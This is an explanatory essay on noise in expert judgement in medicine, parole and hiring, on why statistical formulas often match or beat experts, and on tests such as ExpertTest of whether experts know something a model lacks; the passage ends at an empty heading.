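Radiologists also vary widely when they screen the same kind of images. According to strategy+business, individual radiologists miss anywhere from zero to more than 50% of breast cancers on mammograms. Here the noise implies a known harm, because whether a patient had cancer is a matter of fact.

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, searched the medical literature for more evidence. They kept 11 studies from 2,082 search results and added three from reference lists. None of the 14 discussed noise by that name, so two of the reviewers sorted the findings into the book's categories, not always correctly. One study found that some critical care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. This fits the definition of level noise, but the review lists it as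 stable pattern noise. The individual studies are therefore more useful than the review's count of how many showed each type.

The most informative study is a survey by Rutkow and colleagues, in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later judged the same cases again. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on only five cases, and on eight the majority was below 70%. In the second round, 20% to 29% of responses changed on eight cases, and more than 29% changed on four others.

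These results suggest that roughly two-thirds of the variance in the surgeons' answers was occasion noise, meaning that it came from surgeons disagreeing with themselves. On a typical case, about 75% of surgeons gave the more common answer, and about 25% of answers changed the second time. If every surgeon had given the common answer with probability 0.75 on each occasion, 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of answers would have changed. If every surgeon had held a fixed opinion, none would have. The observed 25% is two-thirds of 37.5%. The estimate is approximate because the two typical figures may come from different cases, and it may be too low if some surgeons remembered their earlier answers.

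Rutkow and colleagues also included nine control cases, and more than 95% of the surgeons agreed on eight of them. The amount of noise an audit finds therefore depends heavily on which cases the auditor picks. A hospital that tests its physicians only on borderline patients will find much more disagreement than it has in daily practice, while one that tests them only on easy patients may conclude that it has no problem.

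Giving people better information doesn't necessarily make them agree. In another survey from the review, neurosurgeons estimated the chance that a patient with a severe brain injury would recover useful function within six months. The middle half of their answers ranged from 10% to 40%, compared with 10% to 50% among neurosurgeons who also received an evidence-based estimate of the patient's prognosis.

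The human judgements that serve as the standard for a model can be noisy too. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two sets of questions that developers use to test software, with answers supplied by people. It found enough noise in the answers to change the measured performance of both humans and systems such as ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount.

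### Parole before and after lunch

Judges don't normally rule on the same prisoner twice under identical conditions, so occasion noise in court is difficult to observe. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, looked for it in the order of cases. They collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges on two Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

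At the start of each session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges and led them to choose the easier option of leaving things as they were. They acknowledged that they had no direct measure of tiredness and couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest. When the researchers asked 16 board members about the order of cases, 15 said that it made no difference, and none identified the actual pattern.

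Each case came up only once, so the comparison is fair only if early and late cases were alike. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. Judges chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case, and the order depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The decline also persisted after they adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme.

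Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judicial decisions at Cornell, suspected from the start that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it (*Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Scientific American, 2011). For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers, prison and court staff and a parole judge, and examined 227 decisions from 12 further days. They concluded that the order was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. These prisoners were also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether it was still as large.

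Glöckner had a different objection, which applies even if the order is random. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge wants to finish a session within an hour, and can tell roughly whether the next case will be long. She will avoid starting a long case just before lunch, and long cases are more often the ones that end well for the prisoner. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit into the remaining time, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, the favourable share of those that still fit is

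(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

Glöckner simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, yet her favourable rulings still become much rarer towards the end of a session. The cases she postpones come first after the break, which raises the rate of favourable rulings at that point. Even when the judge can't guess how long the next case will take, the simulation produces a drop of about 15 percentage points, because Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases out of their graph and those cases were disproportionately long.

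Time management doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the simulation, sessions start with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the real data. Nor is it clear why the first session of the day starts so high, since judges are unlikely to have postponed those cases from the day before. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of the 65-point drop, leaving at least 20 for other causes, such as fatigue or the order in which prisoners with and without lawyers are heard. He couldn't test these explanations on the original data because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access did not allow them to share it.

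The size of the original effect is another reason to doubt it. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual cut-off for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested whether mental effort depletes self-control, they found a difference of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. Danziger and colleagues report in their supplement that the drop is smaller, about 45 points, in the first 80% of cases in each session.

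There is still a decline in the records, and it is reasonable to suspect that part of it is occasion noise. But the 65-point figure should not be used as an estimate of the effect of hunger or tiredness on judges. Evidence from elsewhere suggests smaller and less regular effects. In a large urban court system, release rates at pretrial hearings fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but didn't recover after the meal. In traffic court in Pulaski County, Arkansas, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* has a stronger design because it studies credit officers at a bank where software sets the order of loan applications, and it still attributes some poor decisions to fatigue.

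The dispute matters here because people often cite the parole study as a reason to automate. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, argues that it should not motivate the use of artificial intelligence in law. He makes a good case about this study, but studies in which people judged identical files are better evidence that human judgement is noisy.

### Is the variation really a fault?

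Even when people judge identical files, some of the variation may not be error. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, such as choosing a sentence that fits a crime. A judge who cares most about rehabilitation and one who cares most about deterrence can give different sentences for the same burglary without either getting a fact wrong. Similarly, physicians who agree about a patient's risk can make different decisions because they have different thresholds. Evaluative judgements have no true value to put into the first identity, but the second still works because it uses only the judgements.

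In his conversation with Nesterak, Kahneman replies that noise means *unwanted* variability. He is talking about organisations that want their members to judge consistently, and is happy for film reviewers to differ or for members of a team to contribute different expertise. In the 2018 interview he added that random variation is useful where something then selects the best results, as in evolution. This is a good but partial reply for a hospital or a court. A patient who gets the cautious physician is subject to her values by chance, and nobody at the hospital chose that arrangement.

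Defining noise as unwanted variation leaves open who decides what is unwanted. Kahneman concedes that judges see their own sense of justice as the proper instrument for sentencing. Collins writes that two inconsistent decisions "cannot both be right", which is true of two forecasts of the same number. It is true of criminal sentences only if people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances deserve the same punishment. That seems right for courts, but it is a principle of equal treatment and doesn't follow from the mathematics of error. Some people also accept variation as a consequence of treating each case individually.

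Squared error can also be a bad guide when mistakes have unequal costs. Return to the patient with a 15% risk of a serious complication, and let a needless admission cost 1 and a missed complication 9. The threshold is 10%, so the hospital should admit him. Now suppose that physicians tend to underestimate the risk of such patients. Their average estimate is 8%, but 30% of them put it above 10% and admit him. The expected cost is

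0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 1.35 = 1.20

Then the hospital trains its physicians until they all give the average estimate of 8%. The noise is gone and the bias is unchanged, so the mean squared error has fallen. But every physician now sends the patient home, and the expected cost has risen to 1.35. Kahneman's 2018 claim that reducing either bias or noise improves overall accuracy is true of squared error but doesn't carry over to yes-or-no decisions. The noise was useful only because it offset a shared mistake. A hospital with accurate estimates would admit all such patients, at a cost of 0.85 each. The hospital should look for a shared bias before it trains its physicians to agree.

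A third objection is that the audits use paper files instead of live cases. This matters little for the insurance audit, because underwriters work from files anyway, but it matters more in medicine. Physicians who read a description of a man with gut bleeding can't ask him about his medicines, so one might assume that he takes a blood thinner and another that he doesn't. Their disagreement would vanish at the bedside if both asked him, in which case the audit overstates the noise. The audit could also understate it, because at the bedside one physician might ask and the other forget, and because people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

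An audit also doesn't show whether an underwriter differs from her colleagues because of a quirk or a skill. Suppose underwriter C always quotes high for firms with a certain kind of accounts, because she has learnt that they tend to hide losses. Her colleagues haven't noticed this, so her difference from them will count as pattern noise. If the company makes everyone quote the average, it will lose most of the benefit of what she knows. To find out whether she is right, the company has to compare her quotes with the losses that followed.

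According to strategy+business, the book discusses seven objections, from the expense of reducing noise to the loss of individual discretion, and concludes that noise reduction is still worthwhile and even urgent. Kahneman told Nesterak that the aim is to keep human judgement and make it less noisy. Kling thinks the argument leads further. He writes in Econlib that reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave more like machines, and that computers are better at that. He is right about consistency, since a fixed model that uses no randomness gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same data. But its predictions won't reflect what C knows about those accounts unless the pattern is in its data.

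## Why a simple model often beats the expert it imitates

Kling's remark that computers are better than people at consistency fits decades of experiments. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have given experts and statistical formulas the same facts about the same people, then compared their predictions with what happened. The formulas have usually been at least as accurate as the experts. Even a formula that only imitates an expert is often at least as accurate as that expert.

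### Experts against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of "clinical" and "mechanical" prediction. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in her head, whether she works in a clinic or an admissions office, while mechanical prediction applies the same formula or rule to every case. Some studies in this literature used scores on a graduate entrance exam to predict how faculty would rate students who had just finished a PhD. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, Dawes concluded in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas with the best-fitting weights outperform clinical intuition at such tasks.

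*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, later reviewed 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the human judge. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions in studies of health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate.

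The gap can be wider in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
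| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. But a formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts somewhat less accurately for another. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts still did not outperform it.

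Before that correction, the experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. The faculty could see a measure of earlier achievement that the formula left out. One small sample doesn't prove much, but an expert with useful extra information should sometimes predict better than a formula without it.

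These studies mostly test the last step of a judgement, combining the facts. Many of the formulas used interview ratings or other human assessments. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

One objection is that a formula goes out of date when jobs change, whereas an expert can adapt. Kuncel and colleagues reply that a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless the weight on some input should flip from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in this literature. But they measure predictive power by correlation, which reflects how well a formula ranks people and ignores the overall level of its predictions. A bail model that overstates everyone's risk because it was built before courts sent reminders may still rank defendants correctly.

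### Replacing an expert with a copy of herself

An institution has to know the outcomes to fit a formula to them. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether an institution could improve on its experts without knowing the outcomes. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, and who only occasionally learns what happened.

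The method he tested, which psychologists call bootstrapping, starts with a set of cases the expert has already judged. A regression finds the weights for the recorded facts, or *cues*, that best reproduce her judgements. For the next caller, the centre multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results. The total is an estimate of what she would normally say about such a caller, and the centre uses it in place of her actual judgement.

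A regression model of an expert's judgements can outperform her because her judgements contain occasion noise, which largely cancels out when the regression fits weights to hundreds of cases. But the model also discards anything valid in her judgements that a weighted sum can't express, such as a correct belief that two warning signs matter much more together than separately.

Goldberg compared the gain and the loss in data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality test. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should do badly.

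For 25 of the 29 psychologists, a model of the psychologist's judgements predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The improvement was modest, from a typical correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still predicted better than the psychologists they imitated, so the improvement didn't depend on testing the models on the cases used to build them.

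He also averaged all 29 ratings for each patient. These averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of the averages and 0.31 for the typical model of one psychologist. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so modelling the averages removed little more and discarded some real knowledge. But having 29 psychologists read every file is expensive, and a model of one psychologist costs almost nothing to run.

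A model of an expert also keeps her mistakes. If she gives too much weight to a firm handshake, her model will too, for every applicant. An institution that has outcome data should therefore fit a model to the outcomes. In Goldberg's data, predictions from the best-fitting weights correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists use the *lens model* to work out when a copy will beat the original. The name comes from the idea that a person looks at an uncertain outcome through the available cues, as if through a lens. The equation divides her accuracy into two parts:

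accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Accuracy is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. The other terms are also correlations:

- R_e is how well the best linear model of the cues predicts the outcome (e for environment).
- R_s is how well a linear model of the cues reproduces her judgements (s for subject).
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models, so it is high if she gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
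- C is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained, so it is high if she departs from her usual weights in the cases where the outcome also departs from its usual pattern.

The equation comes from rescaling the outcomes and her judgements so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes their correlation the average of their product. Each is the sum of a part that its linear model predicts and a remainder. Multiplying the two linear parts gives the first term, and multiplying the two remainders gives the second. The cross products average zero because regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues.

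Her model reproduces only the linear part of her judgements, but without error, so its accuracy is G × R_e. Suppose R_e and R_s are both 0.7 and G is 0.9. If C is zero, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, while her model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. To match the model, she would need another 0.189 from the second term. That term equals C × √(1 − 0.7²) × √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.51C, so C would have to be about 0.37.

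In Goldberg's study, the average values were R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77, G = 0.68 and C = 0.08. The typical psychologist would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match her model. So the psychologists saw something real that a weighted sum missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. The results varied by hospital. Among 181 patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics, C was 0.19 and G only 0.24, and the typical psychologist beat her model by 0.20 to 0.13.

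Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that C is usually zero or very small. This seriously weakens the claim that experts have special insight, but the result depends on what information the experts had. Goldberg's psychologists had only the test scores, so C could reflect only a cleverer use of those scores. A physician at the bedside can also learn that her patient takes a blood thinner. If the drug isn't among the model's cues, her response to it becomes part of C.

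R_s doesn't separate such knowledge from noise. When it is 0.7, the cues account linearly for 49% of the variance in an expert's judgements, and the other 51% could have any source. Imagine two physicians with the values in the worked example, whom a hospital would think equally erratic if it looked only at how predictable they were. The first physician's departures from her usual weights depend on her mood, so C is zero and her accuracy is 0.44. The second departs from hers when she learns, for example, that a patient takes blood thinners. If her C is 0.5, her accuracy is 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.70, which is better than her model's 0.63.

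### Equal weights and random weights

A model that copies the expert works partly because its exact weights matter little. Dawes calls a linear model *improper* if its weights were not chosen to best fit the outcome. One of his examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and that later small studies had similar results.

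In Goldberg's data, a formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, all with equal weight, had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses. The best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39.

An example shows why crude weights can do so well. Suppose two test scores are uncorrelated with each other, and each correlates 0.3 with job performance. Adding them with equal weights gives a correlation of 0.42. Giving one test twice the weight of the other only reduces it to 0.40. When the cues are positively correlated with each other, as ratings of the same person often are, the choice of weights matters even less.

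Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested an extreme version of this by using random weights. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services firm and a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights, used each set to combine the seven ratings for every candidate, and compared the totals with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. In another version, they drew new random weights for each candidate.

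| Correlation with job performance | Financial firm | Retailer, 1980–88 | Retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum of the seven ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

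Random weights that stayed the same for all candidates beat the psychologists in 77% of the draws at the financial firm and in every draw for both of the retailer's samples. At the retailer, the psychologists did little better than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. (The best-fitting weights look a bit too good here because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates.)

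This doesn't show that each psychologist was inconsistent. Dozens of psychologists assessed the 847 candidates, only about nine to fourteen each, so Yu and Kuncel couldn't measure any one psychologist's accuracy. Each psychologist might have applied her own weights consistently while her colleagues applied different ones. The company would then have been comparing candidates by different standards, and a simple sum would still have helped.

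The psychologists were still useful because they produced the seven ratings that all the formulas used. Random weights work only if they have the right sign, so someone had to know that leadership should count in a candidate's favour. A company without outcome data could therefore let its experts choose and rate the cues, then add up the ratings.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people who make good decisions under time pressure. In their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that intuition can be trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

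A chess player has both regularities to learn and feedback to learn them from. The psychologist at the suicide prevention centre gets little feedback, even if there are regularities to learn. An emergency physician is in between. She soon finds out what happened to some of the patients she admits, but she may never hear about a patient who went home and died in another town. A bail judge gets feedback only on the defendants she releases.

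Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Yu and Kuncel cite research in which more information made people more confident but not always more accurate.

Even when Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, an expert may not beat a model, because a regular environment with good records of outcomes is also excellent for fitting a model. The expert is most likely to win when the regularities involve things she can observe but nobody records, such as how a patient looks when he tries to stand up.

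### What consistency does not buy

A consistent model can still treat people arbitrarily, because the choice of model may itself be arbitrary. *Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. Yu and Kuncel cite a proof that, with three or more cues, infinitely many sets of weights come close to the accuracy of the best set. This explains both predictive multiplicity and why random weights work.

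Suppose one model gives the first of the two uncorrelated tests twice the weight of the second, and another model does the reverse. Both have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, so a company can't choose between them on accuracy. But an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the first test and 0.8 below on the second gets 2 × 1 − 0.8 = +1.2 from the first model and 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 from the second. If the company hires everyone who scores above zero, it will hire her using the first model and reject her using the second.

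Her case isn't rare. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, so if the test scores are normally distributed, the models will disagree about arccos(0.8)/π of all applicants, or about 20%. Once the company picks a model, it no longer sees this disagreement, whereas a noise audit would reveal the same rate of disagreement between two human interviewers.

A language model can give the same job application a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, because it usually generates text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones. Reducing the randomness helps, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Changing the wording of the instructions can also change the rating.

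An organisation can measure this as it would an underwriter's occasion noise, by submitting the same files twice. If the two ratings typically differ by 2 points, the variance between runs is about 2 (half of 2²). Averaging four independent runs would reduce it to 0.5. But if the language model rates everyone with a career gap 3 points too low, their average over four runs will also be 3 points too low.

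A consistent error also concentrates harm on the same people when many institutions use the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same data and threshold, the chance is 20%. Qualified applicants average two wrongful rejections either way, but with the shared model, all ten employers reject the same fifth of them and accept the rest.

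Human employers' mistakes aren't independent either, because people share prejudices and read the same CVs, so the real difference is smaller than in this example. A shared error is also easier to correct once found, since one fix reaches every employer that installs it. But an applicant whom all ten rejected can't easily tell that a single mistake caused the rejections, and no employer will see her succeed elsewhere and learn that it was wrong to reject her.

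## Testing whether a person knows something the model does not

Experts sometimes know a fact that a formula has no input for. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts with formulas, gave the standard example. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema this evening, but a friend knows that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but the injury practically settles the question, so the friend should ignore the formula. Psychologists now call any rare, decisive fact outside a model a *broken leg*.

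People also tend to think they have found a reason to override a model when they haven't. A 1989 article by Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust, quoted on CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, warns that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" when "operating freely".

A few false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on each of 1,000 evenings, and the man has a broken leg on ten of them. He stays home on those ten and on 99 of the others, so the formula is wrong 109 times. A friend who overrides it only for the broken leg cuts the errors to 99. But suppose she also overrides it on 40 other evenings because he looks tired, when tiredness has no effect on whether he goes. She corrects four more errors but makes 36 new ones, which brings the total to 131. Each real exception removes one error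 and each false one adds 0.8 on average, so it takes thirteen false exceptions to outweigh the ten real ones.

The friend who makes 131 errors still has valuable information that the formula lacks. Comparing error counts alone would suggest that she has nothing to offer, so finding out what she knows requires a different kind of test.

### A worse forecaster with extra information

In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues show with a small invented example how far accuracy and information can come apart. The outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X, an unrecorded fact U and chance:

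Y = X + U + ε₁

The model has only X, so its best prediction is X. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive or negative:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign() is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε₂ is her inconsistency. X is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, U anywhere between −1 and 1, and both ε terms have a variance of 1.

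The model's mean squared error is 1.33, of which 1/3 comes from the missing U and 1 from chance. The expert's is 2.67, of which 1/3 comes from her crude use of X, 1/3 from her crude use of U, 1 from chance and 1 from inconsistency. Even if an analyst rescales her estimates to fit the outcomes as well as possible, her error only falls to 1.92.

She can still improve the model's predictions. X is recorded, so the analyst can subtract sign(X) from her estimate, which leaves only her reaction to U and her inconsistency. Adding a quarter of what remains to the model's prediction reduces the error from 1.33 to 1.21, which is lower than she or the model achieves alone.

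A second expert ignores U altogether, so her estimate is Ŷ = sign(X) + ε₂. Her mean squared error is also 2.67, because ignoring U adds 1/3 to it, as much as using U crudely added to the first expert's. But the analyst can't use her estimates to improve on the model, so only the first expert is worth consulting, even though both are equally accurate. With real data, the analyst can't check which expert is reacting to U, because nobody has recorded it.

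### Swapping the expert's judgements

Alur and colleagues' ExpertTest procedure avoids this problem by comparing cases that look the same in the data. For example, a physician might see two patients with identical records, admit one and send the other home. Later, one of the two has a serious complication. If she knew nothing relevant beyond the record, it was luck whether she admitted the right one, and swapping her two decisions would have worked equally well on average. The procedure tests the hypothesis that, among cases with the same X, her judgement Ŷ is statistically independent of the outcome Y.

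The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are as similar as possible, using each case only once.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, for example the share of decisions that turned out wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements but leave the outcomes where they are. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
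5. Count how often the shuffled judgements had a lower loss than the real ones, settling ties at random.

The share from the last step, which the paper calls τ, is the test's p-value. If it is very small, the expert would rarely have done so well by chance, so she was probably using something outside the recorded data.

Most pairs provide no evidence, because a swap leaves the loss unchanged if the physician admitted both patients or if both had the same outcome. In the bleeding study below, only six of the 100 closest pairs differed in both decision and outcome, and the physicians had admitted the right patient in five of the six. Coin tosses would get all six right 1/64 of the time and exactly five right 6/64 of the time. Counting half of the ties (exactly five right) gives a p-value of 1/64 + 3/64, or 6.25%. The 1,000 random shuffles gave 6.1%.

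Most ways of scoring overrides depend on how the analyst weighs needless admissions against missed complications. A physician who admits at 10% risk will look worse than a colleague who admits at 20% if the analyst weighs these errors as the colleague does. ExpertTest also avoids this problem, because it swaps yes-or-no decisions between two patients, which keeps the number of admissions the same. A swap that turns a correct pair of decisions into a wrong one adds one needless admission and one missed complication, so the result is the same however bad the analyst thinks each error is.

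### The physicians and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. About 42% had an adverse outcome (an urgent procedure, death or a return to hospital). The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score.

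| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but it sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. Counting correct decisions treats a needless admission and a missed bleed as equally bad, which no hospital believes. The guideline rule, which admits patients with scores above 1, is a fairer rival. Among these patients it would have avoided about 190 needless admissions and missed about 15 more adverse outcomes than the physicians did. It is therefore better only if a missed outcome is less than about 12 times as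 bad as a needless admission. (This ratio is rough because the published percentages are rounded.)

A hospital could reasonably prefer the score on this evidence, but the physicians passed ExpertTest easily. In the table, a pair is informative if the two patients differed in both decision and outcome. The patients in each pair had identical inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

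| Pairs used | Informative pairs | Informative pairs with the right patient admitted | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

One possible explanation is that the physicians used the same information as the score, but in finer detail. The score converts haemoglobin and three other measurements into a few points, so two patients with the same points can have different blood results. When Alur and colleagues paired patients on the original measurements instead, no two patients were exactly alike, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, physicians still chose correctly in 36 of the 42 informative ones.

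This is strong evidence that the decisions reflected something outside the score's nine inputs, but weaker evidence that physicians had information no model could have. Age isn't one of the nine inputs, so a physician who admitted more of her older patients could pass the test, and a hospital could easily add age to a model. The inputs also leave out which hospital the patient went to. If one of the three hospitals had sicker patients than their records suggested, and its physicians admitted more patients of every kind, admission would be associated with bad outcomes even if no physician could tell which patients were at higher risk.

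The definition of an adverse outcome may also make the physicians look more accurate than they were. It includes urgent treatment, which admission makes possible, though a specialist usually decides whether to give it. Suppose a specialist treats an admitted patient for a bleed that would have stopped by itself. The treatment counts as an adverse outcome, so the admission looks justified. Had the physician sent him home, he would have recovered and the discharge would have counted as correct. Patients who went home and later bled are also missing from the data if they went to a hospital outside the system. These effects are unlikely to explain all of a 66-to-4 split, since admission alone would have to multiply the odds of a recorded adverse outcome by about 16, but they could explain some of it.

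### Cases that no model can tell apart

ExpertTest needs pairs of nearly identical cases, which become scarce as records grow more detailed. One of the paper's simulations used 500 cases with only three recorded inputs each and an expert who had no private information. When the test had to use all 250 possible pairs, many were poorly matched, and it falsely detected private information in every run. Using fewer pairs avoids this but makes real private information harder to detect. With 200 cases and 25 pairs, an expert had to choose correctly in about 75% of pairs for the test to detect her private information four times out of five. With 1,200 cases and 150 pairs, 60% was enough.

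Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical cases with cases that no available model can usefully tell apart. They start with a class of models that the institution could realistically use, such as all small decision trees, or eight particular neural networks. A group of cases S is *indistinguishable* if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

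The covariance measures how much a model's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcomes. Risk can still differ greatly between groups, perhaps 10% in one and 60% in another, but once an analyst knows a patient's group, the models' predictions add little information.

The method then uses human judgement only inside the groups. For each group, the analyst fits a regression to past cases to predict the outcome from the expert's judgement. For a new case, she finds its group and puts the expert's judgement into that group's regression. If the expert's judgements in some group are unrelated to the outcomes, the regression gives them a weight of zero and the prediction is the group's average outcome.

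Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, within each group, this beats every model in the class by a known margin:

error with the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

Both errors are mean squared errors, and the covariance is taken within the group. A regression on Ŷ reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² divided by the variance of Ŷ. Because Ŷ is a judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance. The 2α term accounts for the small improvement a model might still achieve within the group.

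For example, suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a group have a complication. The physician admits 35 of these 50 and 15 of the others. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. The best prediction that ignores her decisions is 50% for every patient, with a squared error of 0.25. Using her decisions changes the best prediction to 70% for the patients she admits and 30% for the rest, which reduces the error to 0.21.

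The guarantee assumes that the analyst has found groups that really are indistinguishable and has enough data to estimate the regressions. Finding such groups is hard for a rich class of models, and there may be several ways to divide the same cases.

### Eight models and three radiologists

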